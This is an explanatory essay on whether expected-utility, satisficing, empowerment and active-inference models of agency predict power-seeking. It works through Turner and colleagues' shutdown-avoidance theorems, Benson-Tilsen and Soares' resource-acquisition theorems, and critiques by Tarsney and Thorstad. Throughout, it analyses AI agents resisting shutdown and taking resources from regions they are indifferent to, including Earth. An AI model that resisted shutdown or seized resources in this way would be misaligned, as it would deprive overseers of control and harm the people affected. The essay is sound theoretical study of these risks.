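# Do different formal models of agency predict the same power-seeking?

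## What are the four models of agency, and what would it mean for them to agree?

In decision theory and AI research, power-seeking means choosing actions that preserve or expand what an agent can bring about later. Two forms of it are staying in operation and acquiring resources such as money, energy, tools or access. Since the late 2000s, several researchers have argued that capable agents will tend to do both, whatever their final goals, because almost any goal is easier to achieve for an agent that still exists and has resources. This claim is called instrumental convergence.

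Most arguments that agents will seek power model the agent as an expected utility maximiser. Satisficing, empowerment maximisation and active inference are rival models, and each has its own implications for how an agent treats survival and resources. If all four models led to the same behaviour, that would look like evidence that the behaviour comes from agency itself rather than from one way of formalising it. The strength of that evidence would depend on how different the four models really are.

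### The common vocabulary

An agent is a system that chooses among actions, and its choice affects what happens next. A state describes everything the model tracks about the situation at one moment, such as a robot's location, its charge, and whether it is on. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When an agent passes through a series of states, researchers usually assign a number to each state and call it a reward.

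A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent multiplies a reward t steps away by γ to the power t, so if γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead counts for about 0.35 now. When γ is close to 1, distant rewards count nearly as much as immediate ones.

A Markov decision process combines these pieces. It consists of states, actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the states that may follow. Those probabilities don't depend on earlier history. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and its value is the expected sum of the current reward, γ times the next reward, γ² times the one after, and so on. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) proves its theorems about power-seeking in this setting. It represents shutdown as a terminal state, where every action leads back to the same state. This doesn't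 make shutdown bad, since its reward can be anything, including the highest in the model.

### Four accounts of choice

An expected utility maximiser needs a utility for every outcome and the probability of each outcome given each action. For each action, it multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results, then takes the action with the largest total: EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker facing a 60% chance of rain. Being dry but encumbered with an umbrella is worth 5, being wet 0, and being dry and free 10, so taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 4. Changing the three utilities to 4, 2 and 8 keeps the order of preference, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4. The choice therefore depends on the gaps between utilities as well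 as their ranking. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern foundation in 1944 by proving that anyone whose preferences between gambles obey a few consistency rules acts as if maximising expected utility. Those preferences need not be selfish, since a parent may prefer to die rather than let a child die. The theory also doesn't assume a wish to survive, which is an input only if someone includes it in the utilities.

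The satisficer comes from Herbert Simon's 1955 article *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, which objected that there was no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. Simon's model can work with just two pay-offs, 1 for satisfactory outcomes and 0 for the rest, with the boundary at what psychologists call the aspiration level. Someone selling a house might set that level at $15,000. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 would then both be satisfactory, and a seller who has to answer each offer before the next one arrives can take the first that is at least $15,000. In Simon's general procedure, the agent picks a set of good-enough outcomes, then looks for an action whose possible outcomes all fall within it. He tried something like this on two chess positions and found that he could cut the lines of play to examine from roughly 10²⁴ to fewer than 100. The procedure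 doesn't guarantee that any action will qualify, and if several do, it doesn't specify which one the agent takes.

Empowerment maximisation is a model of agency without goals. Klyubin and colleagues introduced the measure in 2005, and *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) illustrates it with the example that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open. The only input is a description of how the agent's actions affect what its sensors register later. Empowerment is the greatest amount of information, in bits, that those actions can carry into the later observations, and the agent heads for states where it is high. It measures the influence the agent could have, whether or not the agent uses it, and counts only effects the agent can perceive, so a lever with invisible effects adds nothing. The idea has a biological motivation. Natural selection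 gives feedback too sparsely to shape a response to every situation, so evolution may instead have produced organisms that act as if they were maximising empowerment when they have no specific goal. Salge and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, without a conclusive argument for it.

Karl Friston and others developed active inference in neuroscience as a theory of how brains perceive and act. The agent has a probabilistic model of how its actions lead to observations, and a built-in distribution of preferred states or observations. For a mammal, this distribution would give high probability to a body temperature near normal and almost none to one far from it. The agent picks the plan with the lowest expected free energy, a score that combines distance from the preferred outcomes with the uncertainty about the world that the plan would leave unresolved. The agent has no separate utility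 function, though the built-in distribution serves much the same purpose.

### The informal argument for survival and resources

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference presentation of that paper, argued this using the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so its utility function gives very low scores to actions that allow this, and it will act to prevent being switched off. It will also gather space, time, free energy and matter, because having more of these helps with almost any goal.

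Omohundro argued that such a robot would come to maximise expected utility. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste fuel driving in circles, and competitors can exploit it. A system able to rewrite itself has reason to remove every such flaw, and in the limit it becomes an expected utility maximiser. If this argument works, the other three models describe at most a passing stage, and there is much less reason to compare them with the first. The argument is doubtful, though. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, noted that an agent loses little by keeping some incoherent beliefs if it doesn't expect anyone to exploit them through bets, and that it may save effort by keeping them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes expected utility maximisation in his own proofs, but he is also sceptical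 that exploitation will turn every well-optimised agent into an expected utility maximiser.

In Bostrom's standard wording, the instrumental convergence thesis is that attaining certain instrumental values would make an agent more likely to reach its goal, for many possible goals and in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those values. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that this combines two claims, that certain things would help with many goals and that many agents will pursue them. Money would help with most of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A model of agency must establish the second claim to predict anything about behaviour.

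Bostrom gives separate arguments for why an agent would have reason to seek survival and resources, and the two arguments need different premises. The argument for survival assumes that the agent has a final goal that extends into the future. If the agent survives, it can often make that goal more likely to be achieved, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. This reason weakens if something else would pursue the goal in its place. Software that can copy itself, for example, may place little value on any particular copy, provided that the goal survives.

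The argument for resource acquisition depends on what technology can make from resources and how much effort it takes to gather them. Mature technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything, from faster computers to stronger defences, and a self-replicating probe would make expansion through space nearly effortless after the first launch. Bostrom concedes that without such technology, gathering more may often not be worth the effort, and a latecomer may find that rivals have already taken everything within reach.

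One can therefore hold without the other. An agent whose only goal is to finish a calculation tonight may want more computers but have no reason to survive past tonight. An agent that must keep a lamp burning for a century may need to survive that long but need few resources. Tarsney finds survival easier to derive, because if an agent could reproduce the results of its own death by doing nothing, surviving leaves it every prospect that death would and usually adds others. He calls the link from resources to power "a bit more tenuous", because it requires the idealisation that generic resources help with any end. Turner and colleagues likewise prove results about avoiding shutdown but only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources.

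### The three-door example

We can compare all four models on the same choice using a small test case. An agent goes through one of three doors and cannot come back. On its second step, it moves to one of the final outcomes behind that door and stays there.

| Door | What lies behind it | Final outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| One | Shutdown | 1 |
| Two | A small room | 2, 3 |
| Three | A large room | 4, 5, 6 |

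The agent has no choice left behind door one, but it can choose between two outcomes in the small room and among three in the large room. The large room represents having gathered resources, which give the agent more options. The agent knows the layout, its moves always work, and it can tell the six outcomes apart. Any utilities attach only to the outcomes, not to the rooms. Every outcome is exactly two steps away, so the discount factor reduces their utilities by the same proportion and cannot favour a door.

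In this example, self-preservation means not taking door one, and resource acquisition means taking door three rather than door two. A model can predict whether an agent will do one of these without predicting whether it will do the other.

The three-door example simplifies an environment used by Turner and colleagues, in which the agent can enter a shutdown state, a room on the left or a room on the right. Each room has two states that the agent can move back and forth between, but the agent can stay put in either state only in the right-hand room. The three-door example replaces these loops with a count of outcomes.

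Two features of the set-up favour power-seeking. Opening door three takes no more effort than opening door two, whereas real resources take effort to gather. Shutdown also counts as a single outcome only because the example groups together everything that might happen in the world after the agent is gone.

### How strong a result can be

The statement that a model "predicts" self-preservation can mean several things. The strongest is that the agent preserves itself whatever its goal, so it avoids door one under every assignment of utilities to the six outcomes. A single assignment that sends it through door one refutes this claim.

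A more modest claim is that the behaviour follows for most goals, which requires a way to count goals. Tarsney counts them by imagining an agent with a randomly generated utility function. He requires that swapping utilities among the outcomes never changes how likely an assignment is, that the distribution does not rule out any region of possible assignments, and that the agent is almost surely not indifferent between all outcomes. He then grades convergence by how likely the agent is to choose the option in question over a single alternative. Convergence is weak if the agent is at least as likely to choose the option as the alternative, strict if it is more likely to, and absolute if it does so with probability 1. Absolute convergence comes close to a claim about every goal. Weak convergence allows an even split, so proving it does not by itself give grounds to expect the behaviour. Turner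 and colleagues' theorems also concern most reward functions, not all of them.

Sometimes the behaviour follows because it is written into the objective. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death, and observe that an agent maximising empowerment therefore has a natural aversion to dying. This is correct, but the aversion follows from the quantity they chose to maximise. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, makes a related complaint that if power is defined as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, its usefulness is easy to establish and, for that reason, uninteresting.

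Last, the behaviour may follow only if the designer, or evolution, has already given the agent a preference for it. An active inference agent whose built-in distribution gives high probability to being switched on will try to stay on. So will a maximiser that assigns outcome 1 a lower utility than the other five.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Suppose all four models predict that the agent will avoid door one. Their agreement supports that conclusion to the extent that it would have been surprising if the conclusion were false. If two models both treat shutdown as a single state with no exits, and both reward having more exits, the second was almost bound to give the same result as the first, whether or not real agents resist being switched off. Agreement is stronger evidence when the models differ on the assumption that produces the result.

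The four models are more closely related than their origins in economics, psychology, information theory and neuroscience suggest. Simon's pay-off of 1 or 0 is a coarse utility function. *Active Inference* (2026) shows that empowerment, computed from the agent's own beliefs, rises as a free-energy-minimising agent explores, even if it isn't added as a separate aim. But the paper also notes that once an agent selects its actions by optimising some objective, the range of actions open to it narrows and its empowerment falls.

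A mathematical link between two models does not guarantee that they lead to the same choices. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) compared empowerment with a measure of power based on the probability that a person would attain each of a range of goals. They proved that a quantity that rises with goal attainment can never exceed empowerment. But a person can have high empowerment and still be unable to reach any goal they might hold, as with a control panel whose switches all work but operate the wrong things. In simulations of random one-step environments, the scores in their chain of bounds were correlated but ranked the same state highest only about half the time, even though the simulations excluded the cases constructed to make the scores diverge.

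A correlation between two models' scores is therefore too weak a test of agreement. The test must compare which doors the agents choose and why. It must also account for the outcome counts of one, two and three, which all four models take from the example. If the models' shared prediction reverses when shutdown contains four outcomes instead of one, that prediction depends on how the outcomes are counted.

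## Why do most expected-utility maximisers avoid being shut down?

In the three-door example, an expected utility maximiser takes door one, which leads to shutdown, whenever shutdown has the highest utility, so the theory can at best show that most such agents avoid shutdown. In a 2021 paper at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, Turner and colleagues gave a way to count the goals under which each choice is best. They proved that when one choice leaves an agent with a larger set of options than another, it is the better choice under most goals. Shutdown leaves only one option, so under most goals it is better to avoid it.

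### What counts as an option

To compare sets of options, Turner and colleagues describe each option by how much time the agent would spend in each state. They call this description a state visit distribution. For a given policy and starting state, it lists the expected number of visits to every state, with later visits discounted:

f(γ) = Σ γᵗ × (probability of being in each state at step t)

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent in the three-door example goes through door three to outcome 4. Its visit to the starting point counts as 1, its visit to the large room as 0.9, and its endless stay in outcome 4 as 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 8.1. The entries add up to 10, or 1/(1 − γ), as they do for every policy.

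A policy's value is the sum of each entry in its visit distribution multiplied by the reward for that state. An optimal agent in effect picks the highest-scoring visit distribution from a list. The environment determines which distributions are on the list, and the agent's goal determines their scores. At the start of the three-door example, the list has six distributions, one for each outcome, but after the agent has shut down it has only one.

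An agent that can stay in either of two states could also alternate between them, but alternating never beats staying in the better one. Turner and colleagues call entries like alternating dominated and can leave them out of their theorems, so having more of them doesn't make a room count as larger.

### How POWER measures a state

Turner and colleagues follow a view in philosophy on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a single reward function R, the value of the best policy from state s, written V*(s, γ), measures how well the agent can achieve that goal. Averaging this value over many reward functions measures its ability to achieve goals in general. With two adjustments, this average becomes POWER:

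POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over reward functions drawn from a chosen distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting in s, which the agent can't control. The remaining rewards have a total weight of γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns their weighted sum into an average per step.

In the three-door example, suppose that each outcome's utility is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent behind door one gets the utility of shutdown, which averages 1/2. In the small room it takes the better of two outcomes, which averages 2/3, and in the large room it takes the best of three, which averages 3/4. These averages are the POWER of the three positions. They are the same with or without discounting, since the agent reaches its final outcome one step after entering the room.

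The general formula for n outcomes is n/(n + 1), so each extra outcome adds less than the one before. POWER also depends on how often the agent can be in each state. In the left-hand room of Turner and colleagues' environment, the agent can stay in one of the two states but can be in the other at most every second step. Without discounting, the POWER of the state where it can stay is 7/12, more than shutdown's 1/2 but less than the right-hand room's 2/3.

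An action counts as seeking more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much of it. For a patient agent, this difference matters mainly when a choice is hard to reverse. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99. A brief pause from which the agent could always return would therefore barely change its POWER, whereas permanent shutdown removes every other option.

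### What "most goals" means

POWER depends on the distribution of goals. If every goal in the distribution gives its highest reward to shutdown, then shutdown has the highest POWER. We would learn little about agents in general from a result that applied only to one convenient distribution, so Turner and colleagues compare each goal with versions that rearrange the same rewards among states.

The orbit of a goal is the set of all goals that can be made by reassigning its utilities among the outcomes. If a goal gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the other five a utility of 0, its orbit has six members, one for each outcome that could have the 1. Door one is the best choice under one of these goals, door two under two of them, and door three under the other three.

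Turner and colleagues compare two doors by what they describe as a vote within the orbit. Each version of the goal that makes one door strictly better counts as a vote for that door, and versions that make the doors equally good aren't counted. A door is at least as good "for most goals" if it gets at least as many votes as the other door in every orbit. This is weaker than the everyday "most", because a tie is enough. For example, if an agent is indifferent between all outcomes, its orbit has a single member and neither door gets a vote. But the requirement covers every orbit, so the conclusion still applies if one starts from an unusual set of utilities.

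The definition also works for distributions over goals, so someone who doesn't know an agent's goal can rearrange a whole probability distribution instead of a single goal. Every member of the orbit counts equally in both cases, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some members than others.

Their orbits also move rewards to and from the states an agent passes through on the way to an outcome. In the three-door example, only the final outcomes have utility, so rearranging the utilities of the six outcomes is enough.

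### The swap argument

Suppose an agent assigns utilities of 10, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 to outcomes 1 to 6, in that order. It goes through door one because it values outcome 1, shutdown, most. If we swap the utilities of outcomes 1 and 4, the list becomes 3, 5, 4, 10, 2, 1, and the agent goes through door three instead. Swapping outcome 1's utility with that of outcome 2, 3, 5 or 6 also produces an agent that avoids shutdown, so we can turn this one goal that favours shutdown into five that don't.

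No two shutdown-favouring goals produce the same variant, because swapping a variant's highest utility with its utility for outcome 1 recovers the original goal. If goals did share variants, the variants might be few and the argument would prove nothing. Since they don't, five times as many goals avoid shutdown as choose it in every orbit of six distinct utilities.

There are 720 ways to assign six distinct utilities to six outcomes. By the same swaps, each outcome comes out best in exactly 120 of them. Counting the outcomes behind each door then solves the example for expected utility maximisers:

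| Door | Final outcomes | POWER with uniform utilities | Assignments that make it the best door |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: shutdown | 1 | 1/2 | 120 of 720 (1/6) |
| Two: small room | 2 | 2/3 | 240 of 720 (1/3) |
| Three: large room | 3 | 3/4 | 360 of 720 (1/2) |

Most maximisers therefore avoid being shut down. The large room is the most common choice, but only half of them choose it, and a third choose the small room because their favourite outcome is there. This example is therefore stronger evidence that maximisers preserve themselves than that they acquire resources.

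A swap can also compare doors two and three directly, even when some utilities are equal. This swap exchanges the utilities of outcomes 2 and 4, and of outcomes 3 and 5. If door two was strictly better before the swap, its best outcome had a higher utility than any outcome behind door three. The swap moves that utility behind door three and leaves door two with only the old utilities of outcomes 4 and 5, so door three becomes strictly better. Different goals stay different after the swap, so door three is strictly better for at least as many goals as door two is. There are also extra goals for which door three is better, because whenever outcome 6 is the best of the five, door three is better both before and after the swap. With distinct utilities, door three is better for 432 goals and door two for 288.

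These majorities come from comparing two doors at a time. The large room beats the small one in 3/5 of assignments, and the small room beats shutdown in 2/3. But only 1/3 of assignments rank all three doors in the order large room, small room, shutdown, because many assignments in one majority are not in the other. Turner and colleagues make the same point about POWER. A typical agent therefore does not rank all its choices by how many options they offer.

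### From three doors to general environments

The general theorems use the same swap, with sets of options in place of single outcomes. They apply to Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, where the agent fully observes the current state and acts optimally for its reward function. The next state can be partly random. One set of options "contains a copy" of another if swapping states in pairs turns every option in the second set into an option in the first.

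Proposition 6.9 compares two actions available in the same state, where the options that follow one action contain a copy of the options that follow the other. It reaches two conclusions about the action with more options:

- It leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions over goals, provided that the agent can't come back to its current state after taking the other action.
- It is optimal at least as often for most goals or distributions over them, provided that the agent can reach the states behind the two actions only by taking one of those actions (or an action with identical effects).

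Both conclusions hold at every discount factor γ. If the action also offers an option outside the copy that could be uniquely best for some goal, the opposite "most" claim is false for any γ strictly between 0 and 1, so the two actions cannot always tie.

The three-door example meets these conditions. If we swap the small room with the large room, outcome 2 with 4, and outcome 3 with 5, the large room's options contain a complete copy of the small room's, with outcome 6 left over. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about risks from AI, Turner gave the example of someone who needs things from the shops. They could phone a friend to ask for a lift or to end the friendship. After the second call, they could still do everything they could have done after the first, except what needs the friend's help.

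An exact copy is a demanding requirement, though. If the large room took one extra step to enter, the agent would reach outcomes 4, 5 and 6 later than outcomes 2 and 3. The visit distributions would no longer match, so Proposition 6.9 would not apply. A door that jammed one time in a hundred would cause the same problem. On AXRP, Turner called the condition "a pretty delicate graphical requirement". He suspected that a tiny change in one transition probability would weaken the conclusion only slightly, but he had not proved this.

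Theorem 6.13 avoids the problem of timing by considering agents that maximise average reward per step over an unlimited future. Anything that happens for only a limited time doesn't affect this average, so only the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state matters. The theorem compares two sets of these long-run patterns. Suppose one set contains a copy of the other, and no state in either set appears in any of the remaining patterns that could be uniquely best. Then for most goals, ending up in the larger set is optimal at least as often as ending up in the smaller one. Ignoring delay makes the theorem more general, but real agents can't do this. Under the theorem's standard, a large room that takes a thousand steps to reach is as good as one next door.

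Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which the agent could stay for ever. If the agent can be sure of reaching at least one other such state, then for most goals it is optimal at least as often to end up somewhere else. If it can reach a third, the opposite claim is false. The corollary doesn't cover passing through a state, so a robot may still cross the centre of a room even though few goals require it to stay there for ever. Shutdown is different because the agent can't leave it. The agent can end up elsewhere only by never entering shutdown, so the corollary also applies to avoiding shutdown.

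The discount factor matters more when the states along the way also have utilities. Suppose the passage behind door one and the two rooms each get a random utility, like the outcomes. An agent with γ close to 0 cares only about the next state, so each door has a 1/3 chance of being best. As γ approaches 1, the time spent in the rooms becomes negligible and the chance that shutdown is best tends towards 1/6. The result therefore depends partly on the assumption that agents care about the distant future.

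### Pac-Man and the labelling of shutdown

Turner and colleagues illustrate the corollary with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They keep the game's rules but discard its scoring, so that a reward function can favour any state. In their example, going left kills the player at once, and the game stays on a "game over" screen that shows the final position. Going in another direction keeps thousands of other long-run possibilities open. Any goal that makes this death optimal can be changed, by swapping rewards, into one that favours another possibility, such as a death on level 53. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though few of them resemble the real score.

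This argument requires the final screens to differ. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked what would happen if every game ended on the same screen. Turner replied that agents maximising average reward would then not necessarily tend to prefer staying alive. If the game is bound to end there eventually, an early death and a late one give the same long-run average. Filan objected that he wouldn't expect a smart agent to behave this way, and Turner suggested looking instead at agents that care a great deal about the future but discount it slightly. The same difficulty would arise for a robot that will eventually wear out, if a model represented every worn-out robot by a single state.

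The three-door example also depends on labelling. If the agent could choose between four different aftermaths of its shutdown, perhaps by leaving different instructions behind, door one would lead to four of the nine outcomes. With distinct utilities, it would be the best door in 4/9 of assignments, against 3/9 for the large room and 2/9 for the small one. Shutdown would be the most common choice, although the agent would still avoid it under most goals. This happens because the agent controls the aftermath. If chance picked one of the four instead, the agent would expect only their average utility, and with independent uniform utilities door one would be best 6% of the time. Shutdown is therefore unattractive because of the assumption that an agent loses its influence over the future when it stops, regardless of how much detail is used to describe the world after shutdown.

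### Why the result is not a tautology

Although POWER is an average of optimal values, its definition does not guarantee that optimal agents seek it. Turner and colleagues show this with a counterexample in which an agent chooses between two actions, with uniform random rewards and no discounting. The first action leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and the second to a state with POWER of 2/3, but the first is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3.

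These numbers come from a simple layout. An agent can go straight to a corridor, or it can go to a lobby, where it may stay for ever or continue into the corridor. From the corridor it can enter one of two offices and stay there. The lobby's POWER is 3/4 because it gives access to three places to stay, including the lobby itself, while the corridor's is 2/3 because it gives access to only the two offices. But the agent has a reason to visit the lobby only if it likes the lobby best of the three, which has a probability of 1/3. If it prefers one of the offices, going through the lobby uses a step that it could have spent in that office.

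An action with more POWER isn't always more likely to be optimal. An action's POWER depends on how well the agent could do after taking it, averaged over all goals, while its chance of being optimal depends on how often it is the best action, even by a small margin. In the layout above, the lobby has more POWER because it adds an option without removing any, but most agents don't need the extra option. On AXRP, Turner compared this to being able to teleport to every place on Earth except one. Most people would go straight to where they wanted to be rather than spend extra time on an upgrade that added the missing place.

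The theorems apply more readily when choosing one option means giving up what the other offers. In the three-door example, an agent can't take the small room now and add the large one later. Permanent shutdown also rules out the alternatives, which explains why self-preservation follows more readily than a general tendency to maximise POWER. An agent that could reach all its preferred outcomes without an extra resource would have no reason to take a detour to get it.

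The count of goals that avoid shutdown also doesn't use the definition of POWER. It depends only on the outcomes each door leads to and the rule that the agent picks its favourite. Someone who rejected POWER as an account of power could still accept that door one is best in only 1/6 of assignments. This partly answers Gallow's complaint about definitions that make power useful automatically. Critics can still dispute the description of the environment, and whether giving every rearranged goal equal weight tells us anything about real goals.

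### How far the theorems reach

The theorems guarantee less than the example shows. In the example, shutdown loses by five to one, but "at least as many votes" allows a majority of any size, or a tie. With n distinct final outcomes, one of them shutdown, shutdown is best for only 1/n of assignments. Turner and colleagues suspected that the incentive to seek power grows in more complex environments but left the question open. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner proved lower limits on the strength of the tendency. As more power is at stake, a greater proportion of goals leads to seeking it.

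The assumption of optimal behaviour is harder to satisfy. An agent's POWER includes anything that some policy could achieve, however hard that policy is to find. By this standard, everyone has the power to win the lottery, because some policy buys the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that has 10 to the power 10¹⁰ actions, knows nothing about its environment, and can go left or right. If it goes left, half of its actions lead to one final state and half to another. If it goes right, it can reach three final states, but two of them each require one particular action, and all the other actions lead to the third. The agent has more POWER on the right. In practice, an agent that learns by trial and error would almost certainly find both final states on the left and only one on the right, so going left would give it more real choice.

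For such cases, they define a version of POWER based on the best policy that the agent knows. In the same environment with uniform rewards and no discounting, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2 at the start. Its POWER is 3/4 once it has found three of the five final states, and 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five. Learning can therefore raise an agent's power even when its environment stays the same. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the theory to many decision-making procedures that aren't optimal.

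Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they physically could. They add that this doesn't prove that superintelligent AI systems would seek power, because learned policies are rarely optimal and most real tasks involve incomplete information. On AXRP, Turner said that for these reasons the paper by itself shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of the risk from real AI. In May 2023 he went further in a note added to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his blog post about the results. He still considered its narrow technical claims correct, but called the post "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. In his later view, reward shapes a system during training, but the trained system need not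 have reward as its goal. This objection doesn't affect the theorems about expected-utility maximisers, but it means they can't be applied to trained systems simply by assuming that those systems maximise reward.

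## Does expected utility also lead to gathering resources?

An agent that avoids shutdown keeps options it already has, but gathering resources means spending time or effort now on options it may want later. Turner and colleagues only conjecture the step from avoiding shutdown to gathering resources and, as Thorstad notes, offer no extended argument for it.

Their theorems about patient agents concern where those agents end up, but money, fuel and tools are mostly useful along the way. Stopping to collect them can also be a detour, like the lobby. In the three-door example, the large room's 3/5 majority over the small one depends on door three being as quick, easy and safe as door two.

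### A world divided into regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models resources directly. It divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step, the agent distributes its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. The resources it commits to a region determine what it can do there, and its action may use them up, return them or produce new ones. Anything that makes new actions possible can count as a resource. A technology, for example, is a resource the agent needs to turn some materials into others.

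The agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for the final state of each region, and it picks the feasible plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if that region's final state doesn't affect its utility, so it acts there only to get more utility from other regions. This lets Benson-Tilsen and Soares test a common reply to worries about powerful AI, that a system with no interest in humans would leave them alone.

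Their main concept is a "cheap lunch", a plan for one region that returns all the resources put into it and at some point yields new ones. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make but later return it. Their formal definition is stricter, because every action in the plan must return the resources it uses. Panels that run at an energy loss for a year would qualify only if the model treated making them and recovering the energy as a single action.

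They prove three theorems about a region that offers a cheap lunch:

- **Theorem 1.** Suppose the agent is indifferent to the region, and the cheap lunch needs only resources that some optimal plan leaves spare. Then at least one optimal plan takes new resources from the region.
- **Theorem 2.** Suppose also that the new resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it ever could without them. Then every optimal plan takes resources from the region.
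- **Theorem 3.** Suppose the agent does care about the region, but the region's state can change its utility by at most Δu. If the gain elsewhere is greater than Δu, every optimal plan still takes resources from the region.

To prove Theorem 1, we add the cheap lunch to an optimal plan that takes nothing from the region. Nothing changes elsewhere and the agent doesn't mind what happens inside the region, so the new plan is just as good. For Theorem 2, the new resources make possible a plan that is better than every plan without them. As an example of Theorem 3, suppose an agent can achieve a utility of 10 elsewhere without the timber from a forest and 14 with it. If the state of the forest affects the agent's utility by at most 3, every optimal plan takes some timber. If the effect can be as large as 5, the theorem doesn't apply and the agent may leave the forest alone.

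The theorems guarantee only that the agent takes something from a region, not that it takes everything. To show how an agent could take everything, Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a string of m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X represents disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible, but gives some regions more weight than others.

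Suppose one region has a weight of zero and the other regions start with at least m 0s in total. Under every optimal plan, the agent burns all the bits in the unwanted region, or all but one. If two were left, the agent could burn one and use the energy to change a 0 elsewhere into a 1. If there were no 0s elsewhere, the agent must have burned a bit in a region it cares about when it could have burned an unwanted one instead.

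A positive weight doesn't protect a region from interference either. The agent changes the region's 0s into 1s or burns them, leaving at most one 0. Inhabitants who liked their 0s would lose them. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that designers could give a high weight to the region where humans live.

### What the region model leaves out

The model leaves out two of the most common reasons not to gather more resources, delay and lasting loss. Utility depends only on the final state and the agent decides when to stop, so it would wait a million steps for one more useful unit of energy. A cheap lunch, by definition, causes no lasting loss.

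Benson-Tilsen and Soares model other agents only as part of how a region responds, and assume that the agent can predict this response. They conclude that the agent would trade with a region's inhabitants only when trade brought in more than force or other means. They doubt that humans could rely on such trade when facing a far more powerful system. Each square metre of land on Earth receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and living matter stores about ten times as much per square metre. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that to show an indifferent system would leave Earth alone, one would have to show that collecting this energy would take more resources than it yielded. Showing that space has richer sources is not enough. This is a good reply to the claim that abundance elsewhere makes Earth safe, but it depends on the system being powerful enough to collect Earth's energy with few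 resources.

The theorems also don't measure how many goals lead to gathering resources. They start with one utility function and assume that extra resources would let the agent improve something it values. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner calls it "a big assumption" that an agent's utility depends on resources. Strictly, utility in the model depends on the states of regions, and resources matter only because of the actions they allow. But the agent still needs a use for those actions. If every bit it cares about is already a 1, it gains nothing by burning the bits in a region it doesn't care about.

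Self-preservation fits this model less naturally than resource acquisition, because the agent stands outside the world it acts on and nothing in that world can destroy it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest adding a rule that the agent loses all its effective actions if certain regions enter certain states, but they call such solutions "somewhat ad hoc". By contrast, Turner and colleagues' model represents shutdown easily but has no separate account of resources.

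### Power that helps almost any goal

Tarsney works without regions or a special category of resources. His agents face decision trees made up of choices, chance events and final outcomes. An agent's strategy determines a lottery, which is a list of the probabilities of each outcome. The lotteries an agent can choose from in a given position represent its power there. Tarsney compares positions in two narrow ways:

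- **Inclusion.** One position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more.
- **Interiority.** One position gives more power than another if every lottery available in the weaker position lies strictly inside the range available in the stronger one. From any of those lotteries, the agent could then move a little probability from any possible outcome to any other.

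Proposition 1 shows that inclusion is strictly convergent, so an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose the more powerful position, though it may not if it has no use for the extra lotteries. Proposition 2 shows that interiority is absolutely convergent, so the agent chooses the more powerful position with probability 1. Whatever the agent's best lottery in the less powerful position, the more powerful position offers a slightly better lottery, with some probability moved from a worse outcome to a better one.

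The original three-door example satisfies neither condition, because the two rooms lead to different outcomes. To illustrate inclusion, suppose door three led to outcomes 2 and 3 as well as 4, 5 and 6. With distinct utilities, door three would be strictly better than door two under 3/5 of goals. Under the other 2/5, the doors would be equally good, because the best of the five outcomes is available behind both. If indifferent agents toss a coin, 4/5 of all agents choose door three.

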